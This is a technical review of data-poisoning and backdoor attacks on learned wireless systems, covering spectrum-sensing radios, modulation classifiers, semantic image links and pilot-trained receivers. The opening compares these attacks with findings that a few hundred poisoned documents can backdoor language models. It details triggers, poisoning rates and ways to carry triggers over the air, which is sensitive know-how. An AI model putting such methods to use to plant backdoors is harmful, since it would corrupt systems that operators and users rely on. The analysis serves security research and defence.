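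Seddik and Seddik's fourth-root law explains why diluting poisoned examples with clean data weakens an attack only slightly, but not why dilution seemed to have no effect in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. Seddik and Seddik present the law as a mechanism consistent with those findings. But if the number of poisoned examples stays fixed while the clean data grow twentyfold, the law still requires a trigger about 2.1 times as strong, and Souly and colleagues did not strengthen theirs.

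On this evidence, an attack needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, which depends on the model and the behaviour. Adding clean data can make the attack fail when the number of poisoned examples is close to that minimum, but it makes little difference over the ranges tested when the number is well above it.

### What does not carry over to radio links

Training sets for radio links are much smaller. In MNIST, 250 images are 0.4% of the data. At that scale, the number and share of poisoned images rise together, so an experiment that varies only the poisoning rate cannot separate their effects. An experimenter would have to fix the number of poisoned images and vary the number of clean ones, as the studies of language models did.

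A poisoned image can also be used in training more times than a poisoned document. In the attack on a receiver with two transmitters, training passes over the data 100 times, and each pass adds fresh channel noise. If the poisoned set stayed fixed, 100 marked images would give 10,000 noisy examples of the trigger. When the language models were trained from scratch, each poisoned document was used about once. If the number of training steps with poison is what matters, as Souly and colleagues suspect, an attack on a link could take fewer poisoned images than their threshold.

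Channel noise makes the attack harder. A language model receives a trigger phrase exactly as written, so the trigger's presence is almost certain and the poisoned share of the training data hardly matters. On a radio link, noise and whatever the encoder discards limit the evidence that a trigger is present. The ratio of clean to poisoned examples, such as 99 to 1 or 3 to 1, then constrains the attacker, and a higher poisoning rate can make up for a weaker trigger.

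The attacker's access to the training data also differs. Carlini and Terzis, as well as Souly and colleagues, assume that developers gather data from the public web, where a stranger can post 250 documents. An attacker who can only transmit radio signals has no comparable way to add examples to the training data of a link trained over a simulated channel.

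## 2018 to 2021: false spectrum readings and triggers in radio signals

Early research on poisoning in wireless systems dealt with signals rather than images. Much of it concerned cognitive radios, which share a channel with a user who has priority on it, such as a television broadcaster. A cognitive radio measures the power on the channel (spectrum sensing) and transmits when nobody else does. It misses a chance to transmit if it mistakes an idle channel for a busy one, and its signal collides with the priority user's if it makes the opposite error.

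### A radio that learns when the channel is free

In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks*, Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek (2019) simulated such a radio, its receiver, a background transmitter with priority, and an attacker. They had presented part of the work at a military communications conference in 2018.

At the start of each time slot, the radio briefly measures the power on the channel. A neural network then predicts whether the channel is busy or idle, and the radio transmits if the prediction is "idle". When a transmission succeeds, the receiver sends a short acknowledgement at the end of the slot.

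The network uses the ten most recent power readings to predict whether the background transmitter is on. Older readings help because the transmitter, once it starts, keeps transmitting until it has nothing left to send. The network has three hidden layers of 100 units and was trained on 500 examples. In a later run of 500 slots, it recognised all 96 idle slots and mistook two busy slots for idle ones, so the radio transmitted 98 times. Of these transmissions, 95 succeeded.

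Sagduyu and colleagues report two main measures. Normalised throughput is the number of successful transmissions divided by the number of idle slots, here 95/96 (98.96%). The success ratio is the share of all transmissions that succeed, here 95/98 (96.94%). Unlike the attack success rate, it measures the radio's performance rather than the attack's.

### From eavesdropping to false training data

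The attacker has only over-the-air access, so it can't see the radio's readings or labels, but it can detect acknowledgements without decoding them. It begins with an exploratory attack, training its own network to use its own readings to predict whether a slot will end with an acknowledgement. After training on 500 examples, this network missed 4 of 95 successful transmissions and wrongly predicted success in 8 of the other 405 slots.

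An attacker may need fewer than 500 real observations. *Deep Learning for Wireless Communications* (Erpek, O'Shea and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar predictor for a jamming attack. Trained on ten real observations, it had error rates of about 20% and 21%. Adding 500 synthetic observations from a second network reduced the rates to about 8% and 11%.

Whenever the attacker predicts a success, it transmits during the short sensing period, so the radio records high power in an otherwise idle slot. If the radio uses this reading to decide whether to transmit, the attack is evasion. If it stores the reading and later retrains on it, the attack is poisoning. Authors have not always distinguished the two. Shi, Erpek and colleagues (2019), in *Spectrum Data Poisoning with Adversarial Deep Learning*, tested only false readings sent to an already trained network, which is evasion despite the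 title.

In the poisoning version, Sagduyu and colleagues assume that the radio retrains periodically. The attacker can infer the schedule because the accuracy of its own predictions changes each time the radio updates its network. The attacker then sends false signals only while the radio is collecting new training data.

The background transmitter is still off during the false signals, so the radio stores the high readings with the label "idle". From these examples, the network learns that high power sometimes means a free channel. In the experiment, the retrained radio transmitted more often in busy slots, as expected.

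### What poisoning did on its own

Retraining on the false data cut normalised throughput from 98.96% to 87.27%. The table gives the results for each attack, with the counts for the two combined attacks calculated from the published percentages.

| Attack | Transmissions in 500 slots | Successes / idle slots | Normalised throughput | Success ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 95 / 96 | 98.96% | 96.94% |
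| Poisoned retraining | 158 | 96 / 110 | 87.27% | 60.76% |
| Evasion | 4 | 3 / 96 | 3.13% | 75.00% |
| Poisoned retraining, then evasion | 4 | 3 / 110 | 2.72% | 75.00% |
| Jamming | 98 | 40 / 96 | 41.67% | 40.82% |
| Poisoned retraining, then jamming | 158 | 41 / 110 | 37.27% | 25.95% |

The fall in throughput is a poor measure of the damage. The poisoned radio completed 96 transmissions, one more than the clean radio, but its later test happened to contain 110 idle slots, compared with 96 in the clean radio's test. Eight of the poisoned radio's successes came in busy slots, where it should not have transmitted. Counting only its successes in idle slots gives 88 out of 110, or 80%.

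The effect is clearer in the number of collisions. The clean radio transmitted in two busy slots, and the poisoned one in 69. These transmissions waste the radio's energy and interfere with the user who has priority.

Evasion reduced throughput far more than poisoning did. When the radio received false readings during operation, it nearly stopped transmitting and completed only three transmissions. Adding poisoning lowered the reported throughput from 3.13% to 2.72%, but only because the same three transmissions were divided by a larger number of idle slots.

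The jamming results show the same pattern. A jammer transmits over the data, which takes nine times as long as the sensing period. Sagduyu and colleagues gave it enough energy to jam one slot in nine, or about 55 in 500. This leaves 40 of the clean radio's 95 successes and 41 of the poisoned radio's 96, which match the reported figures of 41.67% and 37.27%. One passage of the paper gives 5.45% for poisoning followed by jamming, which conflicts with this calculation and with the paper's table and introduction. Poisoning did not reduce the number of successful transmissions in either combination.

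Poisoning is stealthy because the attacker transmits only in the sensing periods of the retraining phase. The attacker can then stay silent while the radio keeps making mistakes, so anyone monitoring the data transmissions will find no jamming signal.

Sagduyu and colleagues do not state how many examples the radio retrained on or how many of them the attacker corrupted. If the attacker behaved as it did when its predictor was tested, it transmitted in about 99 of every 500 slots, or 20%. Each reading appears in ten successive training examples, so if the false readings were scattered at random, about 89% of the examples would contain at least one. Busy and idle slots come in runs, so the actual share of corrupted examples was probably lower, but it could still be far above 20%.

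### The Internet-of-Things study

Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek (2019) found a much larger effect in *IoT Network Security from the Perspective of Adversarial Deep Learning*. They placed a similar radio in a network of connected devices (the Internet of Things) and changed the positions of the transmitters. They report how often the network mistakes an idle slot for a busy one (a false alarm) and a busy slot for an idle one (a misdetection).

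Retraining on false sensing data raised the radio's false-alarm rate from 2.68% to 65.18% and its misdetection rate from 1.03% to 29.64%. Normalised throughput fell from 96.43% to 46.43%, and the success ratio fell from 95.58% to 33.77%. The percentages correspond to 112 idle slots in 500, in which successful transmissions fell from 108 to 52. The poisoned radio also transmitted in about 115 busy slots, up from four.

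The results table has another row, labeled simply "poisoning attack", with a throughput of 8.04%. This is an evasion result, because the attacker sent false readings to a network that had already been trained. As in the other paper, evasion reduced throughput more than poisoning did.

Poisoning may have worked better in the Internet-of-Things study because of where the transmitters were. In the spectrum-poisoning paper, the attacker's signal reached the radio with half the average power of the background transmitter's, so the network had some chance of telling the two signals apart. In the Internet-of-Things study, the distances imply about 80% of the power. False readings would then look much more like real busy ones, and labelling them "idle" would confuse the network more. Sagduyu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the amount of corrupted data may also have differed between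 the studies.

They also attacked the labels by radio. In this version, the target radio labels a slot "idle" if its transmission brings an acknowledgement and "busy" if it does not. An attacker who jams the data prevents the acknowledgement, so the radio stores the wrong label. Over-the-air access is therefore enough to cause false labels when a system labels slots by the outcome of its own transmissions.

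After the radio was retrained on 1,000 additional samples under this jamming attack, its normalised throughput was 46.40%. The comparison with the unattacked radio is doubtful because the two tests may have used different traffic. The published percentages for the attack fit a test with 403 idle slots in 500, while those for the unattacked radio fit one with 112.

Sagduyu and colleagues give a figure of 1,000 additional samples for the jamming version but not for the false sensing data, and they do not state how many samples were corrupted in either version. An attacker who predicted every success of the unattacked radio would have transmitted in about 22% of slots. Neither paper reports a comparison with a radio retrained on clean data, but both radios were so accurate beforehand that clean retraining would be unlikely to cause losses this large.

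A variant in the Internet-of-Things study offers limited evidence about the effect of corrupting less data. The radio stays silent for two slots whenever it detects a user with priority. The attacker imitates that user to trigger the pause, so it needs to act 46.20% less often. Retraining on the resulting data lowered throughput only from 79.62% to 74.23%. Sagduyu and colleagues attribute the weak effect to the smaller number of attacks, but the traffic and the radio's rules also differed.

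### When the radio poisons the attacker

The spectrum-poisoning paper varies the amount of corruption in its defence, in which the radio corrupts the attacker's training data. The radio sometimes transmits when its network predicts a busy channel, or stays silent when it predicts an idle one. It makes these deliberate mistakes when its network is most confident, because its behaviour is most predictable then. The attacker records the misleading outcomes and trains its predictor on wrong labels.

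Deliberate mistakes equal to 10% of all samples raised the radio's throughput under the evasion attack from 3.13% to 15.63%. Throughput reached 41.67% with 20% mistakes and peaked at 76.04% with 60%, then fell to 56.25% with 80%. At the peak, the attacker's two error rates had risen from about 2% and 4% to about 17% and 69%.

These figures overstate the value of the defence. The success ratio at the peak was only 18.07%, which implies that the radio transmitted in about 404 of 500 slots to complete 73 transmissions. Part of the recovery probably came from transmitting so often, which a user with priority would not tolerate. The results show that heavy label corruption can ruin a predictor, but they don't isolate the effect on training, because the corruption also changes the radio's behaviour.

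### A phase shift as a trigger

False spectrum readings degrade decisions in general. The attack in *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning* instead plants a backdoor in a network that recognises how a transmitter has modulated its signal. Such a network could provide simple authentication by admitting only signals with a permitted modulation.

Digital modulation represents bits as points on a plane. A point's distance from the centre is the signal's amplitude, and its angle is the phase. 8PSK uses eight points on a circle, and QAM16 uses sixteen points in a square grid. The receiver records each point as two numbers, I and Q.

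To poison the training data, the attacker takes examples of QAM16, rotates all their points by the same angle θ and changes their label to 8PSK. The rotation turns each point (I, Q) into

(I cos θ + Q sin θ, −I sin θ + Q cos θ)

The rotation leaves I² + Q² unchanged, so the trigger does not change the signal's amplitude or power. Later, the attacker transmits a QAM16 signal with the same rotation to make the receiver classify it as 8PSK. The attacker does not need to know the state of the channel. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu report that a small rotation angle is enough.

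The attacker needs access to the stored examples to relabel them, as in *BadNets*, but needs no knowledge of the network. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu suggest that the attacker could plant the relabeled examples in a public dataset.

The researchers used a public collection of signals with 11 modulations at signal-to-noise ratios from −20 to 18 dB. Each example contains 128 points. For the attack, they trained a convolutional network to distinguish only two of the modulations, 8PSK and QAM16. They used 80% of the data for training and averaged the results over 50 repetitions.

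With 100 poisoned examples, the attack success rate exceeded 90% at every SNR. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu describe these as 10% of all samples. The collection has 1,000 examples of each modulation at each SNR, so the 10% appears to be a share of the QAM16 examples at one SNR, or about 5% of the examples of both modulations at that SNR. With 400 poisoned examples, accuracy on clean signals stayed very close to that of an unpoisoned network.

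A high attack success rate at low SNR may not indicate a backdoor. At −20 dB, noise largely obscures both the modulation and a small rotation. A network that classified every signal as 8PSK would have an attack success rate of 100%. With equal numbers of both modulations, it would also classify half of the clean signals correctly, the same as guessing. The reported clean accuracy averages over both modulations, so it would not reveal this bias. Accuracy on clean QAM16 signals alone would show whether the network was responding to the trigger. At high SNR, where an unpoisoned network can distinguish the modulations, high clean accuracy is much better evidence of a real backdoor.

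Davaslioglu and Sagduyu also tried to remove the backdoor by randomly rotating the training and test signals so that no particular angle would stand out, but this substantially reduced accuracy on clean signals. They had more success looking for poisoned examples in the network's internal activity. Grouping similar patterns of activity exposed the attack even when few examples were poisoned, but a statistical test for outliers was not effective with so few.

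### Later attacks on spectrum sensing

In *Attacking Spectrum Sensing With Adversarial Deep Learning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced a trigger to attacks on spectrum sensing. They call their attack data poisoning combined with jamming, but it works as a backdoor. The trigger is a weak waveform designed to resemble noise and to lie mostly in frequencies that the real signal hardly uses.

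The attacker adds two kinds of mislabelled example to the training data: a real signal combined with the waveform, labelled "no signal", and the waveform alone, labelled "signal". When the attacker later transmits the waveform, the network should give the wrong answer whether or not the channel is busy. The attacker needs access to the training data and its labels, which is more access than the 2019 spectrum attack required.

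Liu and colleagues tested the attack on a 33-layer network. At an SNR of 10 dB, a waveform with a maximum amplitude of 0.003, in the dataset's units, lowered the network's accuracy from 92% to nearly 50%. At half that amplitude, the attack was only about as effective as a simple evasion attack that required no poisoning. When the training was not poisoned, the waveform lowered accuracy less than that evasion attack at both amplitudes.

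A network that guessed between "signal" and "no signal" would also be 50% accurate, while a backdoor that always worked would push accuracy on attacked inputs towards zero. The result therefore shows that the waveform made the network unreliable, but not that the attacker could reliably choose its answer.

At −6 dB, the network was right about 68% of the time without an attack, and the poisoned waveform was less effective than the simple evasion attack, as the theory of noisy triggers would predict. On other networks, the poisoning attack remained effective, while the evasion attacks became much less effective. Liu and colleagues do not report what share of the training data they poisoned, so readers cannot tell from the results how much poisoned data the attack needs.

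Other research on false spectrum data concerns networks of sensors. In *When Attackers Meet AI* (2019), several sensors report to a fusion centre, which combines their readings to decide whether the channel is free. An attacker who controls some of the sensors learns how the centre decides and sends misleading reports. *Detecting Adversarial Spectrum Attacks via Distance to Decision Boundary Statistics* (2024) addresses the same threat. These attacks target the centre's decisions during operation and involve no retraining. *Deep Learning Frameworks for Cognitive Radio Networks* (2024), a review, still lists spectrum-data poisoning as an open research problem.

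### From choosing a label to rebuilding a signal

The networks in these studies choose between two answers, such as busy or idle. Some learned radio links of the time also worked by classification. Erpek and colleagues describe one that sends four bits, or one of 16 possible messages, in seven channel uses. Its receiver assigns each message a probability and picks the most likely one, so the result is either right or wrong. An attack on an image decoder, by contrast, can blur the picture slightly, replace part of it or turn it into another picture, and error rates for labels don't show which of these happened.

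The studies also involved no trained encoder. The poisoned networks only interpreted received signals, and the transmitters used fixed signals. The experiments therefore could not show how poisoning changes what a JSCC encoder sends, or whether a trigger in an image would survive encoding.

The retraining attack, which combines corrupted readings with correct labels, may not work against an image decoder. If an attacker added interference to the decoder's training signals but the target images were still correct, the decoder would learn to rebuild those images despite the interference. This could reduce quality somewhat on clean signals, but it could also make the link more robust. The damage to spectrum sensing therefore does not show that an attacker with only a radio could do lasting harm to a link that rebuilds images.

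## 2022 and 2023: changing the meaning of transmitted images

In December 2022, Yalin Sagduyu, Tugba Erpek, Sennur Ulukus and Aylin Yener released two papers on the digit link, one mainly about evasion and the other about a backdoor. Both were formally published in 2023.

### An evasion test and an untested warning

In the evasion paper, *Is Semantic Communications Secure?*, the attacker can alter the picture before encoding, for instance by placing a small object in front of a camera, or interfere with the received signal.

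Near its end, the paper states that an attacker can poison the features and labels of the image data, the radio data or both, and that the trained networks can then make errors both in rebuilding the signal and in recovering its meaning. The paper does not test this and measures only evasion attacks. In their 2024 overview, Sagduyu and colleagues describe poisoning at the encoder's input and over the air, but again measure only evasion.

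The test on images uses the fast gradient sign method. For each pixel, the attacker works back through the classifier, decoder and encoder to find out whether a brighter value would raise or lower the classifier's loss S. The attacker then shifts every pixel by the same amount ε in the direction that raises it:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇S)

Here ∇S lists the slope of S with respect to each pixel. Computing it requires full knowledge of all three networks. At an SNR of 5 dB, with 40 channel uses and ε = 0.3, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0.11 and the MSE was 0.09. Sagduyu and colleagues call this error small and conclude that the attack can destroy the meaning of a picture that still arrives with little distortion.

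An MSE of 0.09 is nearly five times the clean link's 0.019 at the same settings. It is also close to the variance of the digit images, which is 0.095 according to the standard deviation of 0.3081 given for the training pixels in *MNIST mean and std*, a post on a machine-learning course's forum. A receiver that output the same average grey for every pixel, without using the radio signal, would have an MSE of about 0.095.

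Always showing the average of all the digit images, a blurred blob, would be a better guess, with an error of about 0.067 per pixel. This error equals the images' variance per pixel, which can be calculated from figures in the tutorial *Principal components analysis (PCA)*. The two main directions in which the images vary have a combined variance of 8.93, which is 16.9% of the total, so the total is about 52.7 across 784 pixels.

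| What the receiver shows | MSE | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Clean link, 5 dB, 40 channel uses | 0.019 | 17.2 dB |
| The average digit image, whatever was sent | 0.067 | 11.7 dB |
| Attacked link, ε = 0.3 | 0.09 | 10.5 dB |
| One uniform grey | 0.095 | 10.2 dB |

If the MSE compares the output with the clean original, the attacked link did worse than a decoder that always outputs the same blurred image. The accuracy of 0.11 is consistent with this. *MNIST Dataset* lists 1,135 ones among the 10,000 test images, so a classifier that always answered "one" would score slightly higher.

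The reported MSE may overstate the damage to the picture. Shifting every pixel by 0.3 produces an MSE of 0.3² = 0.09, or somewhat less if the attacker keeps the values between 0 and 1, because black pixels can't get darker. The paper does not specify whether the output was compared with the clean image or the altered one. If it was compared with the altered image, a decoder that removed the alteration and rebuilt the clean digit perfectly could still score 0.09. The MSE alone can't distinguish that case from a damaged picture, so it is poor evidence that the picture was preserved.

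The test at 0.3 doesn't show that evasion can change the meaning of a picture that looks right, though this remains plausible. A weaker perturbation would be better evidence. In the same paper, Sagduyu and colleagues found that a radio perturbation was more effective when combined with an image perturbation of strength 0.1. That image perturbation changes the image by an MSE of at most 0.01, about half of the link's own error.

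### Turning fours into nines

In the backdoor paper, Sagduyu and colleagues poison the training data by drawing a small plus sign in a corner of images of fours and changing their labels to nine. The sign's two strokes are each five pixels long and cross in the middle, so it covers nine pixels, all set to full white. After training, the attacker draws the same sign on new fours so that the receiver classifies them as nines.

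The researchers varied one setting at a time around the defaults of 5 dB SNR, 75 channel uses and a Trojan ratio (poisoning rate) of 0.25. They tested SNRs from 0 to 10 dB, 25 to 100 channel uses, and Trojan ratios of 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.365 and 0.5.

They also repeated the attack for every pair of true digit and target digit. The share of marked digits that gave the attacker's answer ranged from 79.92% to 99.21%, with a mean of 90.42%. The single-pixel attacks in *BadNets*, on the same collection of digits but without a radio link, succeeded at least 99.91% of the time. The comparison is loose because the networks and the amounts of poison differed, but a noisy channel should lower the success rate.

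The mean of 0.9042 is a stricter summary than the one in the evasion paper, where Sagduyu and colleagues averaged targeted attack results using only the best target for each true digit, or the best true digit for each target. A backdoor that looks weaker than evasion on these figures may therefore not be weaker.

Even an unpoisoned link would misread a few fours as nines, because some fours look like nines. The setting with a Trojan ratio of 0 checks for this by putting the plus sign on test images but not on training images. The attack was ineffective in that setting, so its success at higher ratios comes from the training and not from the plus sign alone.

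The attacker needs access to the data before training and control over the transmitter's images afterwards. In the experiment, the mark always occupies the same nine pixels of the frame. A sticker on a real object would move within the frame as the camera moved, and the paper doesn't test whether a moving mark works. *BadNets* did test a real sticker, but on a detector that had been trained with marks placed on traffic signs.

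### What the Trojan ratio is a share of

If the Trojan ratio were a share of the whole training set, the highest ratio tested in the paper would require 30,000 marked fours. *MNIST Dataset* lists only 5,842 fours among the training images, and the paper doesn't mention duplicating any.

The ratio is therefore probably a share of the fours. This is an inference, but other details support it. Sagduyu and colleagues describe the poisoned images as a small portion of the training samples, which hardly fits a quarter or a half of everything. The 10% reported in *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning* also appears to be a share of one class. On this reading, the sweep covers these amounts:

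| Trojan ratio | Marked fours | Share of all training images | Clean fours left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 730 | 1.2% | 5,112 |
| 0.25 | 1,460 | 2.4% | 4,382 |
| 0.365 | 2,132 | 3.6% | 3,710 |
| 0.5 | 2,921 | 4.9% | 2,921 |

The last column assumes that the attacker marks the images in place. If the attacker adds marked copies instead, all 5,842 clean fours stay.

Success rose rapidly with the ratio. Accuracy on clean images began to drop, most of all on clean fours, and Sagduyu and colleagues recommend a moderate ratio, such as 0.25, for the attacker. The table suggests that clean fours suffer because half of all fours carry the label nine at a ratio of 0.5. A classifier that couldn't make out the plus sign would then be undecided about every four, marked or clean. At this ratio, the top of the sweep, the backdoor thus becomes ordinary mislabelling, which anyone who tests the link on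 clean fours would notice.

Even the smallest dose in the sweep is 730 images. The experiment shows that 1,460 marked images are enough for a success rate of about 90%, but it does not test for the minimum, and there is no reason to think 1,460 is close to it. Contrastive models have acquired a backdoor from 300 pictures, and language models from 250 documents, in training sets far larger than MNIST.

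Relabelling on this scale also noticeably changes the class sizes. At the default ratio, the training set would contain 4,382 images labelled "four" and 7,409 labelled "nine", while the clean classes range from 5,421 to 6,742 images. Counting the labels would expose the attack on a well-known public dataset like MNIST, but a developer who had just collected new data would have no known counts to compare against.

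### How the mark reaches the classifier

The classifier reads the rebuilt image, so the plus sign must survive the whole link to have any effect. Sagduyu and colleagues found that the attack succeeds more often as the SNR or the number of channel uses increases. They attribute both results to lower reconstruction error, which preserves the plus sign better. The same changes also improve accuracy on clean images.

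More power and more symbols help the attacker in a similar way. The receiver detects the mark by the difference it makes to the whole received signal, relative to the noise. If a fixed share of the encoder's output energy goes to the mark, the energy of that difference is proportional to the power per symbol times the number of symbols. Going from 25 to 100 channel uses would then help the attacker about as much as raising the SNR by 6 dB. Real encoders won't follow this rule exactly, because an encoder with more symbols may also use them to send details it previously dropped.

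It is less obvious why an encoder with 75 outputs would use any of them for a nine-pixel mark that appears in 2.4% of the images. Leaving the mark out of a marked image causes an MSE of 0.011, or about 0.0003 averaged over the whole training set, so the encoder hardly needs to represent it if pixel error is the only criterion.

The semantic part of the loss, which penalises wrong readings, changes the picture. Suppose that the link drops the mark completely, so that rebuilt marked fours look just like clean ones. The classifier's best answer for any four is then "four" with a probability of 0.75 and "nine" with 0.25. Its average loss on fours is

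0.75 × 0.29 + 0.25 × 1.39 = 0.56

Fours make up 9.7% of the images, so this adds about 0.055 to the semantic loss. That loss has a weight of 0.2, so the total loss rises by 0.011, roughly 40 times the increase from pixel errors. Nearly all the pressure to transmit the mark therefore comes from the semantic loss, which the designers added to protect meaning. This estimate assumes that the semantic loss is above its threshold and that the classifier makes no other mistakes. An experiment with the weight set to zero would test the estimate, but the paper doesn't include one.

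A backdoor may work even if the receiver never gets the trigger in its original form. In *Task-Oriented Communications for NextG*, Sagduyu, Ulukus and Yener (2022) planted a backdoor in a link that does not reconstruct the original signal. A device at the edge of the network records 64 points of a radio signal, and an encoder compresses them into a single point. A network at the base station then uses that point to decide whether the recorded signal used BPSK or QPSK modulation. The attacker rotates the points of some BPSK signals by π/5, or 36 degrees, and relabels those signals as QPSK. Because there are only two possible answers, the attack's success rate is the share of rotated BPSK signals that the link misclassifies as QPSK.

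| Trojan ratio | Rotated BPSK read as QPSK | Clean BPSK read correctly | Clean QPSK read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | 89% | 93% |
| 0.2 | 93% | 87% | 94% |
| 0.3 | 95% | 83% | 95% |
| 0.4 | 96% | 80% | 96% |

These are averages over SNRs from 0 to 10 dB, both for the recording and for the transmission to the base station. They quantify the trade-off from the digit experiment. Raising the ratio from 0.1 to 0.4 increases the attack's success rate by seven percentage points and reduces accuracy on clean BPSK by nine. The last step, from 0.3 to 0.4, adds one point to the success rate and reduces clean BPSK accuracy by three. Accuracy on clean QPSK improves because the network predicts QPSK more often.

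The training set had 4,000 signals, about half of them BPSK. At the lowest poisoning ratio, the attacker corrupted about 200 or 400 signals, depending on whether the ratio is a share of the BPSK signals or of the whole training set. Even 400 is well below 730, the smallest number of images poisoned in the digit sweep, although distinguishing two modulations is a much simpler task than distinguishing ten digits.

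A single transmitted point has little room for both the message and a copy of the trigger. The encoder can instead learn to map a rotated BPSK signal to a point that means "QPSK", so that the base station receives an ordinary message with the wrong content. This mechanism is a guess, because Sagduyu and colleagues don't examine the transmitted points. It would explain their finding that a higher SNR helps the attack at both noisy steps, since a clearer recording makes the rotation easier to detect and a clearer channel delivers the message more reliably.

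The encoder in the digit link has less freedom, because the decoder's output has to match the marked four pixel by pixel. A signal that meant only "nine" would produce the wrong picture. The encoder therefore has to convey a four with a plus sign, which the classifier then misclassifies.

### Why clean pictures come through unharmed

In the digit experiment, adding more marked images to the training set did not change the reconstruction error on clean images. The decoder is trained to reproduce each marked image as it is, so producing a wrong picture never lowers the pixel part of the loss. The false labels affect only the semantic part, and distorting clean digits would not lower that part.

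For images marked with the plus sign, the reconstruction error fell as the Trojan ratio rose, because the link reconstructs the sign better when it has appeared more often in training. An owner who monitored only pixel error would find nothing wrong with the clean images and would see the error on marked images fall as the attack grew stronger.

The backdoor therefore damages meaning but not reconstruction, which is half of what the evasion paper warns of. Neither of the December 2022 papers shows poisoning that makes the receiver rebuild the wrong signal. By the averaging argument for corrupted targets, an attacker would have to change the decoder's targets rather than the labels to cause that.

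A 2026 experiment by the same group is consistent with this. In an attack on a receiver with two transmitters, Sagduyu and colleagues kept the correct images as targets on the poisoned training steps and replaced only one label. Averaged over both transmitters and all attack settings, PSNR fell by about 0.12 dB and structural similarity by about 1.35%, while classification accuracy on clean signals fell by 0.07%. That system used colour photographs and a fading channel, so the result doesn't depend on the images being as simple as handwritten digits.

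### From a mark on the image to a signal on the air

Sagduyu and colleagues describe how to launch the same attack without touching the image. The attacker runs the encoder E twice, on the clean image x and on the marked image x + m, and subtracts the results:

δ = E(x + m) − E(x)

If the attacker transmits δ while the legitimate transmitter sends E(x), the two signals add up at the receiver, which gets

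E(x) + δ + n = E(x + m) + n

This is exactly what it would have received if someone had drawn the plus sign on the image. The paper treats the two triggers as equivalent, which they are in theory, but all of its results come from marks on images.

The obstacle is that δ depends on the image. The encoder's first layer has 196 units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the pixels and outputs zero if the sum is negative. If the mark never switched any unit on or off, it would add the same amount to the signal for every image, and one recorded waveform would be enough. Any unit that the mark does switch makes δ vary with the image. To match δ exactly, the attacker would have to know the image while the transmitter is sending it. An average of δ over many fours might be close enough, but this would need to be tested.

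An attacker also has to know the encoder's parameters to compute δ, and has to make it arrive with the right strength, phase and timing. The 2026 experiment gives an idea of how much timing matters. Its trigger is the same random waveform for every image, so the attacker doesn't need the encoder's parameters, but the trigger has to be present in the training signals. Sagduyu and colleagues found that the success rate fell almost to the level of random guessing when the trigger's position relative to the legitimate signal differed between training and use. Training with randomly shifted triggers largely fixed this. With a trigger at a tenth of the signal's power and a poisoning rate of 0.1 per training step, the attack kept 94.60% of its original success over a range of five symbol positions and 91.52% over ten.

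Only an attacker who can interfere with the training can make that repair. An attacker who poisoned stored images and then hoped to switch to a radio trigger would have to hit the right position at the first attempt. Changing the label requires at least data access in any case. One way to gain training control is to supply finished software. Sagduyu and colleagues point to O-RAN, a set of open standards that lets mobile operators run programs from outside developers in their radio networks. A developer could release a program that contains a poisoned network and works normally until the trigger appears.

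### The price of lower power and fewer symbols

The attack becomes more successful as the SNR and the number of channel uses increase, so Sagduyu and colleagues advise designers to reduce both to a level where the attack is much less effective but clean digits remain easy to read.

Cutting power reduces image quality fairly little. In the evasion paper's figures for 40 channel uses, lowering the SNR from 5 to 0 dB, or cutting the power to about a third, raises the MSE by just over a third. Lowering it from 10 to 0 dB, or to a tenth of the power, reduces the PSNR by about 2 dB. The more serious loss is in digit recognition. Clean accuracy falls along with the attack's success as the SNR drops, and the paper gives no power level at which the attack fails while the link still works well. Lower power would also affect every image, attacked or not.

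The attacker can also respond by poisoning more training images. The researchers changed one setting at a time, so they never tested a weaker signal together with a higher Trojan ratio. The probability argument for noisy triggers implies that the receiver needs less evidence of a mark when more of the training fours carry it. For an ideal receiver, raising the Trojan ratio from 0.25 to 0.365 would roughly offset a 3 dB cut in power. This would require poisoning 672 more images and would somewhat reduce accuracy on clean fours. A larger plus sign might also offset the cut, without any more poisoned images.

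Low power may even suit some attackers, since Wan and colleagues later trained a backdoor to activate when the SNR is low.

Using fewer channel uses saves bandwidth and makes the attack less successful, but it also makes a poisoned link much less accurate on clean digits. In the poisoned link, both the attack's success and the accuracy on clean digits rose rapidly as symbols were added. Without an attack, extra symbols improved accuracy only slightly, so an owner who gave up some symbols would lose little accuracy only if the link were unpoisoned.

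If an owner knew how accurate a clean link with 25 channel uses should be, and theirs was clearly less accurate, they would have reason to suspect poisoning. But someone who buys a finished network or trains only on poisoned data has no trustworthy benchmark for that comparison.

A narrow link does not guarantee protection either. The BPSK link in *Task-Oriented Communications for NextG* sends one point per signal, far less than the 25 channel uses that were the fewest in the digit sweep, and its backdoor still succeeded 89% to 96% of the time. The receiver does not have to rebuild a picture, so the single point can carry just the poisoned answer. Reducing channel uses probably works better when the trigger has to fit through the link along with the rest of an image than when the network sends only the meaning.

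## 2024 onwards: corrupted pilots and training shared by many users

An attacker with only a radio can't poison the digit link, but can poison some newer receivers because they keep learning from the signals they receive. Other networks learn from many users at once, and any of those users can corrupt what the network learns.

### Receivers that keep learning

A radio channel changes as people and vehicles move, so a receiver trained for one channel soon makes mistakes. To help the receiver adapt, transmitters regularly send pilots, which are symbols it knows in advance. An online-learning receiver uses each pilot as a training example, with the received signal as the input and the known symbol as the label. It updates its network on the latest pilots and then uses the network to read the data that follow.

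An attacker who transmits during the pilots changes the features, but the labels stay correct because the receiver already has them stored. False spectrum readings corrupt a cognitive radio's retraining the same way, but a receiver that learns from pilots retrains much more often.

Wu, Jiang and colleagues simulated an attack on such receivers in *Transfer-based Adversarial Poisoning Attacks for Online (MIMO-)Deep Receivers* (2024). In their system, four antennas transmit at the same time and four receive. Each transmitting antenna sends one of four symbols, and the signals overlap at the receiver, which has to work out which of 4⁴ = 256 combinations was sent. Each block of transmissions has 200 pilots followed by 50,000 data symbols. For every block, the receiver trains on the pilots 300 times, starting from the network it had after the previous block.

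Two hundred pilots can't cover all 256 combinations. If the pilots are random, only about 139 of the combinations will appear in a block, and the receiver has to infer what the others look like. A network trained on so few examples tends to overfit, learning their accidental details. Wu and colleagues consider this the main weakness that their attack exploits.

They tested four receivers:

- A plain network with four layers has one output for each of the 256 combinations.
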